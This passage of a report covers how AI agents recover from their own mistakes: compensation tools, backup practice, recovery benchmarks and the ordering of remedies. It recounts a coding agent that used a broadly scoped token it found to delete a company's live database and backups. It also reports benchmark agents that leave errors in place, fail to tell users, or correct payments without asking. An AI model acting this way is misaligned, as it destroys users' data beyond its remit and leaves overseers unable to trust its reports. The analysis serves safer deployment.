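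4. If no alternative works, RAC reads the log, builds a graph of the calls and sorts it so that dependent steps come before the steps they depend on.
5. For each call, RAC looks for a *compensator*, a tool that offsets the effect, and fills in its inputs from the log. To cancel the flight, it needs the confirmation number that the booking tool returned.
6. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the reversal to the agent's record, so that the agent does not go on to tell the traveller that the trip is booked.

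A developer can name the compensators in the agent's settings, or a tool's maker can name the tool's compensator in its Model Context Protocol description, where every agent that uses the tool can find it. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to choose one. A language model can influence the retries, the alternatives and the choice of compensator, although Perera and colleagues call their recovery software deterministic.

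In the published pseudocode, RAC sorts the calls by their position in the log and undoes the latest first, so that each call is undone before any earlier call it depends on. But RAC rolls back every call, because it does not use the dependency graph to identify the ones that a failure affects. If the agent had also renewed the traveller's parking permit in the same run, RAC would try to cancel the permit because no rental car was available. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave narrower rollbacks to later work.

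Compensation itself may fail. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, RAC logs the error and reports it to the user. In the pseudocode, this also ends the rollback, so the flight stays booked until someone deals with it. Stopping makes sense if cancelling the flight would make the hotel problem worse, but if the two bookings are independent, stopping only leaves more to undo later. Either way, the user needs a list of what RAC has cancelled and what is still booked.

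### Do the tests support the claimed gain?

Perera and colleagues claim that on complex problems RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, than existing recovery methods based on language models, in both time and *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes and that largely determine its cost. The main comparison is with SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance. SagaLLM's published code did not run properly, so Perera's team repaired it and filled in missing parts, and the original might have performed differently.

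Each problem was run three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, SagaLLM took 1.5 times as long as RAC on the airline tasks and 3 times as long on the retail tasks, but used less than 10% more tokens. On the telecoms tasks, RAC used about 1.8 times as much time and as many tokens as SagaLLM, but completed 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM completed only 2%. The two success rates were still almost the same, because the benchmark also counts a clean handover to a person as a success.

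REALM-Bench, a set of planning problems, is harder. Perera and colleagues used five of its problems and added three in which something fails that the task description does not mention. Dividing SagaLLM's figures by RAC's gives these ratios, where anything above 1 favours RAC:

| Problem | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to a wedding | 43 | 25 |
| Thanksgiving dinner | 39 | 26 |
| Travel to a wedding, with a traffic accident | 14 | 1.7 |
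| Thanksgiving dinner, with a delayed flight | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Jobs on three machines | 15 | 5.6 |
| Added: a machine breaks down temporarily | 30 | 7.9 |
| Added: a machine breaks down for good | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Added: the third of three flight bookings fails | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The claim about time holds for all eight problems and understates the result for five of them. The claim about tokens holds for six. It fails for the two that come closest to full reversal, the permanent breakdown and the three flights. These are the two problems that an agent cannot complete and has to leave without side effects.

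SagaLLM is also an expensive method to beat. On the five original problems, an ordinary agent without any recovery software succeeded in all 15 runs, and on three of them it used fewer tokens than RAC. With Gemini on REALM-Bench, RAC raised the success rate only when the failure was unexpected. On τ²-bench, where the task descriptions mention the possible failures, it also beat the ordinary agent, with success rates of 97% against 82% on the airline tasks, 100% against 90% on the retail tasks and 99% against 45% on the telecoms tasks. The researchers repeated the three added problems with GPT-5.4, a stronger OpenAI model, and RAC's advantage shrank:

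| Successful runs out of three, Gemini 2.5 Flash / GPT-5.4 | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Third flight booking fails | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Total out of nine | 0 / 3 | 3 / 6 | 4 / 1 | 8 / 6 |

RAC did much better than an agent that had only recovery instructions in its prompt when both used the weaker model, but the two tied with the stronger one. No method handled the flight-booking task under GPT-5.4, which only required cancelling two bookings after the third had failed. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model invented information.

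The paper acknowledges that three runs per problem are too few to support many firm conclusions. Its figures also conflict for the Thanksgiving dinner problem, where one table lists three successes out of three for RAC with Gemini and another lists one. The tests support using RAC with cheaper models, especially when failures are hard to predict, but they do not show that it can reliably reverse a chain of real bookings.

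### Tools without a known compensator

If RAC finds no compensator for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. Printing can't be undone, and raising an error every time an agent printed something would interfere with normal use.

The assumption is wrong for the tools with the most lasting effects. If the travel agent emails the hotel a copy of the traveller's passport, no tool can take it back. RAC would skip the email and could finish the rollback without reporting that the hotel still has the copy. Its pseudocode has no status for an effect that can't be offset.

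Perera and colleagues reply that no compensation system can do anything about an action that has no compensating action. Such a system could still report the action, even though it can't undo it. If the rollback report listed the email, an employee could ask the hotel to delete the attachment. The researchers suggest letting users decide how to treat tools that have no compensating action, or asking a language model whether an action has side effects.

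A deployer can solve most of the problem before the agent runs by recording whether each tool only reads data and, if not, which other tool, if any, compensates for its effects. Any unlabelled tool should count as impossible to undo, as it does in Waghmare and Sufi's software. Someone would have to label the print command only once to prevent further interruptions.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

SagaLLM keeps three kinds of information outside the agents: data about the task, a log of what the agents did and why, and a graph of which steps depend on which. Unlike RAC, it uses the graph to decide which steps a failure affects. Separate checking agents review the work, each with a short context so that it does not overlook the rules. In travel planning, if a check fails badly, for example because a flight has sold out, SagaLLM cancels the completed bookings and replans the affected part of the trip.

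Chang and Geng's experiments give little evidence about reversal. In March 2025 they gave four REALM-Bench problems to four language models and showed the errors in the resulting schedules. The models only produced plans, so there were no bookings to cancel. Chang and Geng explain how SagaLLM's design would avoid these errors, but they report no success rates for it. They also state that only SagaLLM handled a traffic alert correctly, although OpenAI's o1 produced a schedule that they call feasible and that got everyone to the wedding photographs on time.

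One of the errors shows why a reversal needs a log kept outside the model. After the alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached at 12:40. A model that loses track of events in this way cannot be relied on to list what needs cancelling.

In Perera and colleagues' tests, replanning was also SagaLLM's main weakness. When they removed the limits on tokens and attempts for the permanently broken machine, SagaLLM replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up. This wastes money even on a simulator, and with real bookings each unnecessary cancellation could also carry a fee.

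*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses reversal to repair cloud services. It divides the work between agents that detect a failure, diagnose it and try to fix it. The system keeps its changes on an undo stack and reverses the latest first. The aim is *transactional no-regression*, which the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) explains as the ability to roll a failed fix back to a safe state. An agent can then try a second fix without the side effects of the first.

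STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen et al. attribute part of this to the no-regression rule. The figure counts successful fixes, so it does not measure how often the undo worked. The setting also favours reversal, because most changes to a cloud service's configuration have a known earlier value that the operator has the authority to restore. Some harm still remains, since an undo stack cannot recover orders that customers were unable to place during a failed fix.

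### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The agent was running in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test version. This also deleted the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

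Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose.

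Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Jacobs writes that the newest usable backup was three months old and treats everything since then as permanently lost. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Jer Crane, the company's founder, spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

Those accounts omit the later recovery. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Most likely, Railway restored the database, including the missing months, and the reports of permanent loss describe the situation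 before the recovery. The claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway, and Crane's message confirms the recovery but not its extent.

Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has arranged backups. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used to restore the data. He explains that the deletion made Crane's backups look unavailable on the website, so Crane had good reason to think they were gone. Crane could not start the recovery himself and had to wait about three days for Railway. Any bookings his customers had re-entered by then would have had to be merged with the restored data.

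Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and the backups. Such a delay leaves time to reverse a deletion, but it helps only if someone notices before the delay ends.

It also covers only one way of losing data. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for the same help after a command inside a working database destroyed a business's tables. According to the reply, PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, which Railway's safeguards cover, but a command inside the database counts as ordinary use, which Railway cannot reverse unless the customer has made backups. An agent with database access can easily issue such a command.

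### The lost television season

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the competition show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

TV4 investigated the loss and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster has not published the details and has an interest in how the public sees the loss, but anonymous sources are not enough to override its denial. The case should not count as an established failure by an AI agent.

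There is better evidence that the backup failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, confirmed the failure and said the raw footage had survived. The producers can't restore the season, but they can edit it again from that footage, which will take hundreds of people. They had this expensive second option because the source material was kept apart from the finished product.

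### What a backup needs

A backup has to be separate from the agent's credentials, meaning that nothing the agent can log in to, and no token it could find, can delete the copy. Railway's off-site copies met this requirement, but PocketOS's own backups did not, because they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

A single deletion can destroy copies stored in several places. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. The fund's data was replicated across regions, but those copies were deleted too, and the fund recovered using a backup with another company. An agent with control of a whole cloud account could cause the same kind of loss, so a deployer should keep at least one copy under a different account, preferably with a different provider.

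A backup also has to be *recent*, because a deployer can lose everything recorded since the last copy. If the shop takes 200 orders a day and makes one backup each night, a deletion just before the next backup loses nearly 200 orders. Point-in-time recovery can reduce the loss to a few minutes of orders. The shop also has to keep older copies, because an agent's error may go unnoticed. If an agent corrupts customer addresses on the first of the month, the shop discovers it on the tenth, and it keeps nightly backups for only a week, those backups all contain the corrupted addresses.

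A deployer needs to choose carefully which backup to restore. On Railway, restoring a backup removes all the newer ones, so a deployer that goes back to Monday's and then finds that Wednesday's was also sound may no longer have Wednesday's. It should first export the newer backups or, where possible, restore into a separate system and compare the copies.

Finally, full reversal requires that someone has *tested the restore*. Voss recounts that staff at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted 300 gigabytes of live data in 2017 and then found that none of their five backup mechanisms had been working. The support thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes a Railway customer who had intact backups of about 1.1 gigabytes but could not use them, because every attempt to restore them produced a disk that never connected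 to the database and that the system then discarded.

A useful test restores the backup to a separate system, compares its record count with the live database's, opens a few of the restored records and times the whole process. The person running it should use only the instructions and passwords that would still be available if the main system were gone. The shop would also benefit from checking that the restored copy includes payment and booking numbers, since without them it could restore its own database but not compensate for anything outside it.

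## Can an agent repair its own error?

An agent can sometimes repair its own error, but in published tests agents rarely did so without detailed help. Many agents that corrected the wrong value left another part of the job undone. *Correcting an error* means removing the faulty effect. *Completing a recovery* also requires leaving other data intact, finishing the original task and telling the user, if there is one, about the error.

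Suppose the shop's customer wants a refund for one item and a new delivery address for the rest of the order. The agent refunds £480 instead of £48, then corrects the error by getting £432 back. The recovery is still incomplete if the agent forgets to change the address, takes the £432 from another customer's account, or never mentions the mistake.

### How SecondChance works

SecondChance, the source of the 129 errors mentioned earlier, scores these outcomes separately. Dokme and colleagues found the errors by having ten models attempt 487 tasks. In the 4,568 usable runs, software flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the reference solutions. The researchers chose 129 of these by a fixed procedure that did not depend on how well any model later recovered. Of the 129, 54 come from AppWorld, 38 from telecoms and banking tasks in τ²-bench, where another model plays the customer, and 37 from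 BFCL, a test with scripted user requests.

For each error, the researchers saved the environment and the agent's record immediately after the faulty action, so that every model could take over from the same point. Each model did so with four levels of help:

- *None.* The model simply continued.
- *A notice.* One sentence told it that an earlier action was a mistake.
- *The location.* The notice also identified the faulty action.
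- *A repair plan.* The model also learned what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers had found a way, and when to involve the user.

Twelve models took part, although the two that ran on OpenAI's own service, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini, skipped AppWorld. This gave 5,760 continuations, which the researchers scored on several measures, including these four:

| Score | Requirement |
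|---|---|
| Correction | The faulty effect is gone when the run ends |
| Protected state | Data that the agent had no reason to change is intact |
| Task success | The run passes the environment's original test |
| Disclosure | The agent told the user about the error, before or after correcting it |

A complete recovery requires the first three. In conversations with a user, it also requires disclosure, changes that comply with the company's policy, no false claims, and an outcome that meets the user's stated goal. The agent does not have to ask before making the correction.

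The researchers also checked in advance whether each error could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57 errors and proved from the environment's code that 15 could not be fixed. They could not determine whether the other 57 had a fix.

### Does it help to point out the error?

Three combinations of model and error dropped out for technical reasons, which left 1,437 runs at each level of help:

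| Help | All models: errors corrected | All models: recoveries completed | GPT-6.1 Sol: errors corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: recoveries completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 1,437 | 22 | 16 of 75 | 12 |
| Notice | 33 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Location | 33 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Repair plan | 151 | 72 | 32 | 20 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. It made more than half of the unaided corrections. The other eleven models together corrected 12 errors in 1,362 unaided runs.

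For most models, a notice or the location made almost no difference. Knowing which call was wrong does not tell an agent what the right value was or how to restore it. The truthful note that helped agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment included the correct value. Hints helped GPT-6.1 Sol more when it was talking to a customer. On the 38 τ²-bench errors, it completed 8 recoveries without help, 9 with a notice, 11 with the location and 13 with a plan. On the scripted BFCL tasks, neither a notice nor the location improved its results.

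A plan helped much more, but even with one, the models together corrected only about one error in ten and completed one recovery in twenty. These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, while six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%.

### Corrected but not recovered

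With a plan, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors, but it completed no recovery because it did not achieve the user's goal in any of the ten cases. In BFCL, the models left the task unfinished after 35 of their 72 plan-assisted corrections. In AppWorld, 4 of 25 such corrections came with damage to protected data.

In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the environment's own test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place. A deployer that measures its agent only by completed tasks would count all 84 as successes.

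Without a plan, most models also rarely told the user about the error. On the 18 τ²-bench errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74% of its runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%, even when the researchers had pointed out the mistake. With a plan, six models told the user in more than 60% of their runs, but telling the user did not always lead to a repair. The small model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs with a plan and corrected it in none. In 26% of its runs on these 18 errors, across all four levels of help, it left the error uncorrected and made a further change to the same account or phone line, such as enabling roaming again.

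Agents may also make a correction without asking. When GPT-6.1 Sol knew only the location of the error, it completed 11 recoveries and asked for agreement in one of them. In a supplementary study with three runs for each of the 18 errors, Dokme and colleagues applied a stricter rule that required the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement first. Under this rule, GPT-6.1 Sol's complete recoveries fell from 32 to 2 when it had the location, and from 44 to 43 when it had a plan that told it to ask. A deployer that wants customers to agree before money moves should therefore put that instruction in the plan. Asking takes somewhat longer. In the main study, complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with a plan and 11 without one.

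### When can an error still be fixed?

Twelve of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected by every model, in every run and at every level of help. Nine of the 12 come from AppWorld, which GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted, so a stronger model might have fixed some of them. Deleted records were especially difficult to restore, and agents succeeded in only 2 of 60 runs even with a plan. A demonstrated fix proves that permitted actions can correct the data, but the agent may lack the information to choose them.

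Dokme and colleagues also studied when an error stops being correctable. They examined the state after each action in 30 BFCL runs, looking for either a working repair or proof that none was possible. In nine runs, the faulty action itself made the error uncorrectable, so only a check before that action could have preserved the earlier state. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run, so even a check then would have been in time. The researchers could not settle the other seven.

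"Uncorrectable" here means that nobody can restore the exact earlier state. In one of the nine runs, the user asked the agent to add a company to a list of stocks to watch, and the agent placed an order for a share instead. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it or reset the order counter. A deployer could still cancel the order if it has not gone through, and many would accept that as compensation.

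Agents with a plan later undid 13 of the 84 corrections they had made in BFCL, 4 of 58 in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In ten of the BFCL cases, all involving open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the reversal followed actions the user had not requested. A check immediately after the repair would have missed these reversals.

### What does a completed recovery cost?

Failed attempts also use up model calls. To compare costs, Dokme's team divided each model's total calls by the number of recoveries it completed. The table shows the results for plan-assisted runs on the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix:

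| Model | Recoveries completed, of 37 | Median calls per run | Calls per completed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10 | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 | 12 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 | 7 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 7 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 10 | 391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 9 | 415 |

The runs were similar in length, so most of the difference comes from how often they succeeded. The last two figures are each based on a single recovery, and one more success would have roughly halved them. The price of a call also varies between models, and the figures exclude the work of preparing the repair plans. Still, a model with a low price per call can be an expensive way to repair errors if it rarely succeeds.

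### Agents that operate a computer screen

The errors in SecondChance were only one action old when a model took over. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that had longer to spread. Its agents operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, and some can also type commands. In one case, an agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies.

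The researchers took 619 failed runs by six agents and identified the decision that caused each failure. They then had each agent resume its own failed runs, without any warning, from a total of 2,250 starting points up to 25 steps after that decision. In the original runs, the error became visible a median of 17 steps after the decision. In 60% of the cases where it became visible at all, it did so only at the last step.

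The agents showed awareness of a problem in at most 44.0% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that rate five steps after the error, but it completed none of the tasks from that point. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, 25.5%, when one success in three attempts counted as completion. That result is based on very few cases, because only 69 of the 2,250 starting points came from GPT 5.5, and these were spread over six takeover points.

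The ability to complete tasks did not guarantee that a model would detect its own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary tasks from a clean start within three attempts, but detected only 7.8% to 18.5% of its own errors.

Noticing the error helped little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error passed the final check, compared with 12.2% of the others. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. The pass rates themselves are uncertain. For one agent, more than 31% of individual runs passed whether or not it noticed the error, yet no agent completed more than 25.5% of tasks within three attempts. These two figures seem to come from different scoring methods. The small gap between the two groups of runs is more informative, since both were scored with the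 same check.

Training improved awareness more than completion. Hu and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. The model's awareness on its own earlier failures rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but full completion rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%. Training on error-free runs of the same tasks raised awareness only to 23.6%, so the recovery examples helped.

*Lost in Recovery* tests the narrower skill of returning a computer to an earlier state. The researchers took successful runs, deliberately made the agent go wrong, and then let it continue. A return counted only if the screen matched the earlier one and the remaining actions of the original run still completed the task. With no instruction to go back and at most two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned in 26.98% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 17.85%, and EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer tasks,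 in 0.86%. With up to ten steps, the first two rates fell to 6.37% and 5.15%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because once an agent repairs the error and continues its task, the computer is no longer in the earlier state.

An explicit instruction to return to a given state raised success by 17.86 percentage points on average. Agents therefore had some ability to do this but did not use it unprompted. In a further test, a separate model looked for errors and chose the state to return to, and the agent then tried to get there. The effect on whole tasks was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success rose from 70.27% to 71.81%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.88% to 51.55%. These differences may be due to chance, since each setting had only two runs, but failed returns could plausibly cause new errors.

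These benchmarks define success differently, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other. However, their results all indicate that recognising an error, repairing it and finishing the task are separate abilities.

### What simulated tasks leave open

These rates don't predict how often a deployed agent would repair its mistakes, because Dokme and colleagues chose errors to cover different kinds of fault and models, not in proportion to how often they occur. Each model also had only one run per error at each level of help in the main study. The 18 τ²-bench errors with a demonstrated fix all come from 14 telecoms tasks.

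Most runs in SecondChance started from another model's record. An agent might question another model's decision more readily than its own, or it might follow unfamiliar reasoning less well, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. In *CUA-Recovery*, each agent resumed its own work, but experts had first removed unrelated earlier mistakes, whereas a deployed agent's record may contain several errors at once.

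In a real shop, by the time someone notices an error, the customer may have spent a mistaken refund, the conversation with the agent may be over, and colleagues may have edited the same order. The simulated tests also provide little evidence about repairs under these conditions, which are probably harder. However, a shop can give its agent a purpose-built repair function or an automatic comparison with the original order, which might raise the success rate well above what these agents achieved with ordinary tools.

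### Dividing the work of a repair

Diagnosis should not depend on the agent that made the error, because most agents did not detect their own mistakes. *CUADebug* (2026) describes a separate agent that looks for the root cause of a failed run and writes guidance for another attempt. This guidance improved the second attempts, and after repeated rounds the results came close to those with a human diagnosis. Most of the evidence comes from rerunning tasks that one model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had failed, so it does not show that such an agent could diagnose a wrong payment. For the shop, an employee with the log and the original order is still the safer choice.

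The agent then has to turn the diagnosis into a plan. The plans in SecondChance used repairs that the researchers had already carried out on a copy of the same situation. A deployer can prepare similarly by writing and testing a procedure for each common error, such as refunding the wrong amount.

When a deployer knows the exact calls that will fix an error, ordinary software should make them. In a further experiment, Dokme and colleagues compared ways of carrying out repairs on 18 BFCL errors, using ten open-weight models:

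| Help | Error corrected at the end, of 180 runs | Recovery completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Plan that lists the exact calls | 74 | 33 |
| Software makes the calls, then the agent continues | 163 | 83 |

Even when given the exact calls to make, the agents corrected fewer than half of the errors. When software made the calls, the agents only had to avoid undoing the repair and finish the task. They still undid the repair in 17 runs and failed to complete more than half of the recoveries. This was partly because the models struggled with the tasks themselves, having succeeded in only 64 of 180 runs from a clean start.

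Verification therefore has to come after the agent has finished, not just after the repair. For the £480 refund, the division could look like this:

| Work | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | An employee with the log and the original order | Establish that £48 was due and list where the wrong figure went |
| Plan | The employee, using a tested procedure | Specify the recovery of £432, the ledger correction and the message, and name the records to leave alone |
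| Execution | Payment and ledger software, then the agent | The software makes the corrections; the agent informs the customer and changes the delivery address |
| Verification | A second employee or an independent program | Check the total refunded, the ledger, the address, the message and other customers' accounts once the agent has finished |

A stronger agent may be able to take on more of the execution. In the repeated telecoms runs, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 44 of 54 recoveries with a plan, compared with 20 without help. The experiment with exact calls did not include this model, so ordinary software may have a smaller advantage over it. A deployer could let it correct restorable ledger entries from a tested plan and compare the results with the order. A payment would still need someone else's approval, because a success rate of 44 in 54 is too low.

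## In what order should remedies be tried, and when should each stop?

A deployer should usually start with the remedy that offers the best chance of success for the resources it uses, which is often a partial correction. It should reverse the action sooner if trying smaller remedies first would leave too little time for reversal, or if the harm is growing. It should also set a limit for each remedy in advance, because it is hard to judge during a repair whether another attempt is worthwhile.

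### Smallest first or reversal first

Much recovery software tries the smallest remedy first. Robust Agent Compensation, for example, retries a failed step, then looks for an alternative, and rolls back only if both fail. The software in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) can retry a failed step, patch it or replan the task, but it rejects a request for a larger remedy until the smaller ones have been exhausted.

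Trying the smallest remedy first keeps the correct parts of the result and disturbs little of the work that followed. But someone has to find out what went wrong, and the faulty result stays in place in the meantime.

The opposite policy is to reverse first and investigate afterwards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* does this for one kind of failure. In its design, a central component decides whether an agent may act, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision. If a control that must approve the action can't carry out its part of the decision, the system rolls back by default. This makes sense when nobody yet knows how far a fault extends, since restoring a saved copy doesn't require a diagnosis. But it also discards whatever the agent got right, and it may take considerable resources.

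A fixed order can waste time on a remedy that doesn't suit the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests software that classifies the failure and then picks a matching repair. For example, it retries after a timeout but rewrites the request if a field is missing. On 100 simulated tasks with injected faults, this software completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried and 93.8% for software that always replanned the whole task.

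The difference was larger when each method had only one recovery attempt. The matching repair then succeeded in 94.0% of runs, full replanning in 88.2% and retrying in 85.3%. Retrying, the smallest remedy, did worst, so a deployer with time for only one attempt has good reason to diagnose the fault first. However, the researchers designed the repairs for the same classes of fault they injected. The simulated tools mostly looked things up or calculated, so there was nothing to reverse.

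*RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robots, sets a separate order of remedies for each kind of failure. If the robot can't find an object, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint. If an action is unsafe, it stops and hands over to a person without trying a smaller remedy first. A deployer could similarly allow corrections for wrong values but go straight to a person when an agent has exposed private data.

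### Success probability divided by cost

Remedies can be ranked by their probability of success divided by the effort they take. Trying them from the highest ratio to the lowest minimizes the expected effort if one successful remedy is enough, the remedies succeed or fail independently, and a failed attempt changes nothing.

The proof compares two neighbouring remedies, A and B, with costs *c* and success probabilities *p*. The deployer pays for the second only if the first fails, so the expected costs are:

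- A first: *c*ᴬ + (1 − *p*ᴬ) × *c*ᴮ
- B first: *c*ᴮ + (1 − *p*ᴮ) × *c*ᴬ

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should come first if *p*ᴬ/*c*ᴬ is greater than *p*ᴮ/*c*ᴮ. Swapping them doesn't affect any other remedy, because the probability that both fail is the same in either order. Swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order therefore improves the sequence, and repeating this puts all the remedies in descending order of *p*/*c*.

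Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, gives the same rule for systems that work if any one of their parts works. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, use the swap argument for repairing devices such as printers. They assume that exactly one component is faulty, so the components' probabilities of being faulty add up to 1. The success probabilities of independent remedies for an agent's error don't have to add up to 1, because several of the remedies might work.

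### A sale with the wrong prices

Suppose the shop's agent sets sale prices on 200 products and gets some of them wrong. Setting a price twice does no harm, so the shop can run the update again without reversing it first. The remedies have these invented costs and chances:

| Remedy | What the shop does | Cost | Chance of success | Percentage points per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correction | Changes the prices that an employee has found to be wrong | £20 | 70% | 3.5 |
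| Supervised re-execution | Runs the update again with an employee approving the prices | £60 | 80% | 1.3 |
| Full reversal | Restores the old price list and re-enters colleagues' later changes | £200 | 95% | 0.5 |

Under the rule, the shop tries the remedies in the order of the table. It always pays £20 for the correction. It pays £60 for the re-run in the 30% of cases where the correction fails, which adds £18 on average. It pays £200 for the reversal in the 6% of cases where both fail, which adds £12. The expected cost is £50.

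If the shop starts with the reversal, it always pays £200. Trying the correction and then the re-run when the reversal fails adds £1.90, for a total of about £202. Both orders leave the prices wrong in 0.3% of cases, so starting with the reversal costs £152 more and is no safer.

This result holds even if the estimates are rough. The correction should come before the reversal if its chance of success is above 9.5%. If it still has a 70% chance, it should come first unless it costs more than £147. That cost must include the diagnosis, so if an employee needs a day to find out which prices are wrong, restoring the old list first may be cheaper.

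### When the reversal window is closing

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of all three remedies failing. Suppose an unrepaired error costs the shop £5,000 because it has to honour orders at the wrong prices. As long as every remedy remains available, all three fail in 0.3% of cases, which adds £15 on average to the cost of either sequence. Starting with the correction then costs £65 on average, and starting with the reversal costs about £217.

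Now suppose the service that stores the price list can restore an earlier version for only two hours, and the correction and re-run together take longer than that. If both fail, the shop can no longer reverse the change. Trying them first costs £38 on average and leaves a 6% chance of losing £5,000, for an expected total of £338. Starting with the reversal still costs about £217, so it is now the better policy.

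But there may be a better order than either. If the correction is quick, the shop can try it, reverse the action if it fails, and leave the slower re-run until last:

| Order | Window stays open | Window closes during the re-run | Window closes during the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, re-run, reversal | £65 | £338 | £338 |
| Reversal, correction, re-run | £217 | £217 | £217 |
| Correction, reversal, re-run | £96 | £96 | £338 |

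The shop should therefore start with the reversal only if even the correction would take too long. If the agent acted at 14:00, the window closes at 16:00. Restoring the list takes 40 minutes, and the shop wants 20 minutes to spare, so it has to start the reversal by 15:00. If the correction takes 20 minutes to make and check, there is time to try it if someone notices the error at 14:30, but not at 14:50.

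If even the correction would take longer than the reversal window stays open, starting with the reversal is cheaper only when an unrepaired error would cost more than about £2,900. Below that, the shop can let the window close and rely on the smaller remedies.

Sometimes the shop can pay to extend the window, for example by having the service keep the old version for another day. In the last column of the table, this would lower the best available cost from £217 to £65, so the extension is worth up to £152. If the correction already fits within the window, the extra time is worth only £31.

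### When the rule does not apply

One remedy often fails for the same reason as another. If the employee is using an outdated list of sale prices, both the correction and the re-run will produce wrong prices. Suppose the re-run's chance of success falls from 80% to 40% once the correction has failed. If the window closes in the meantime, starting with the correction now costs £938, while starting with the reversal costs about £247 if the reversal is as reliable as before. The shop should then choose a second remedy that doesn't rely on the employee's list, such as restoring a saved copy.

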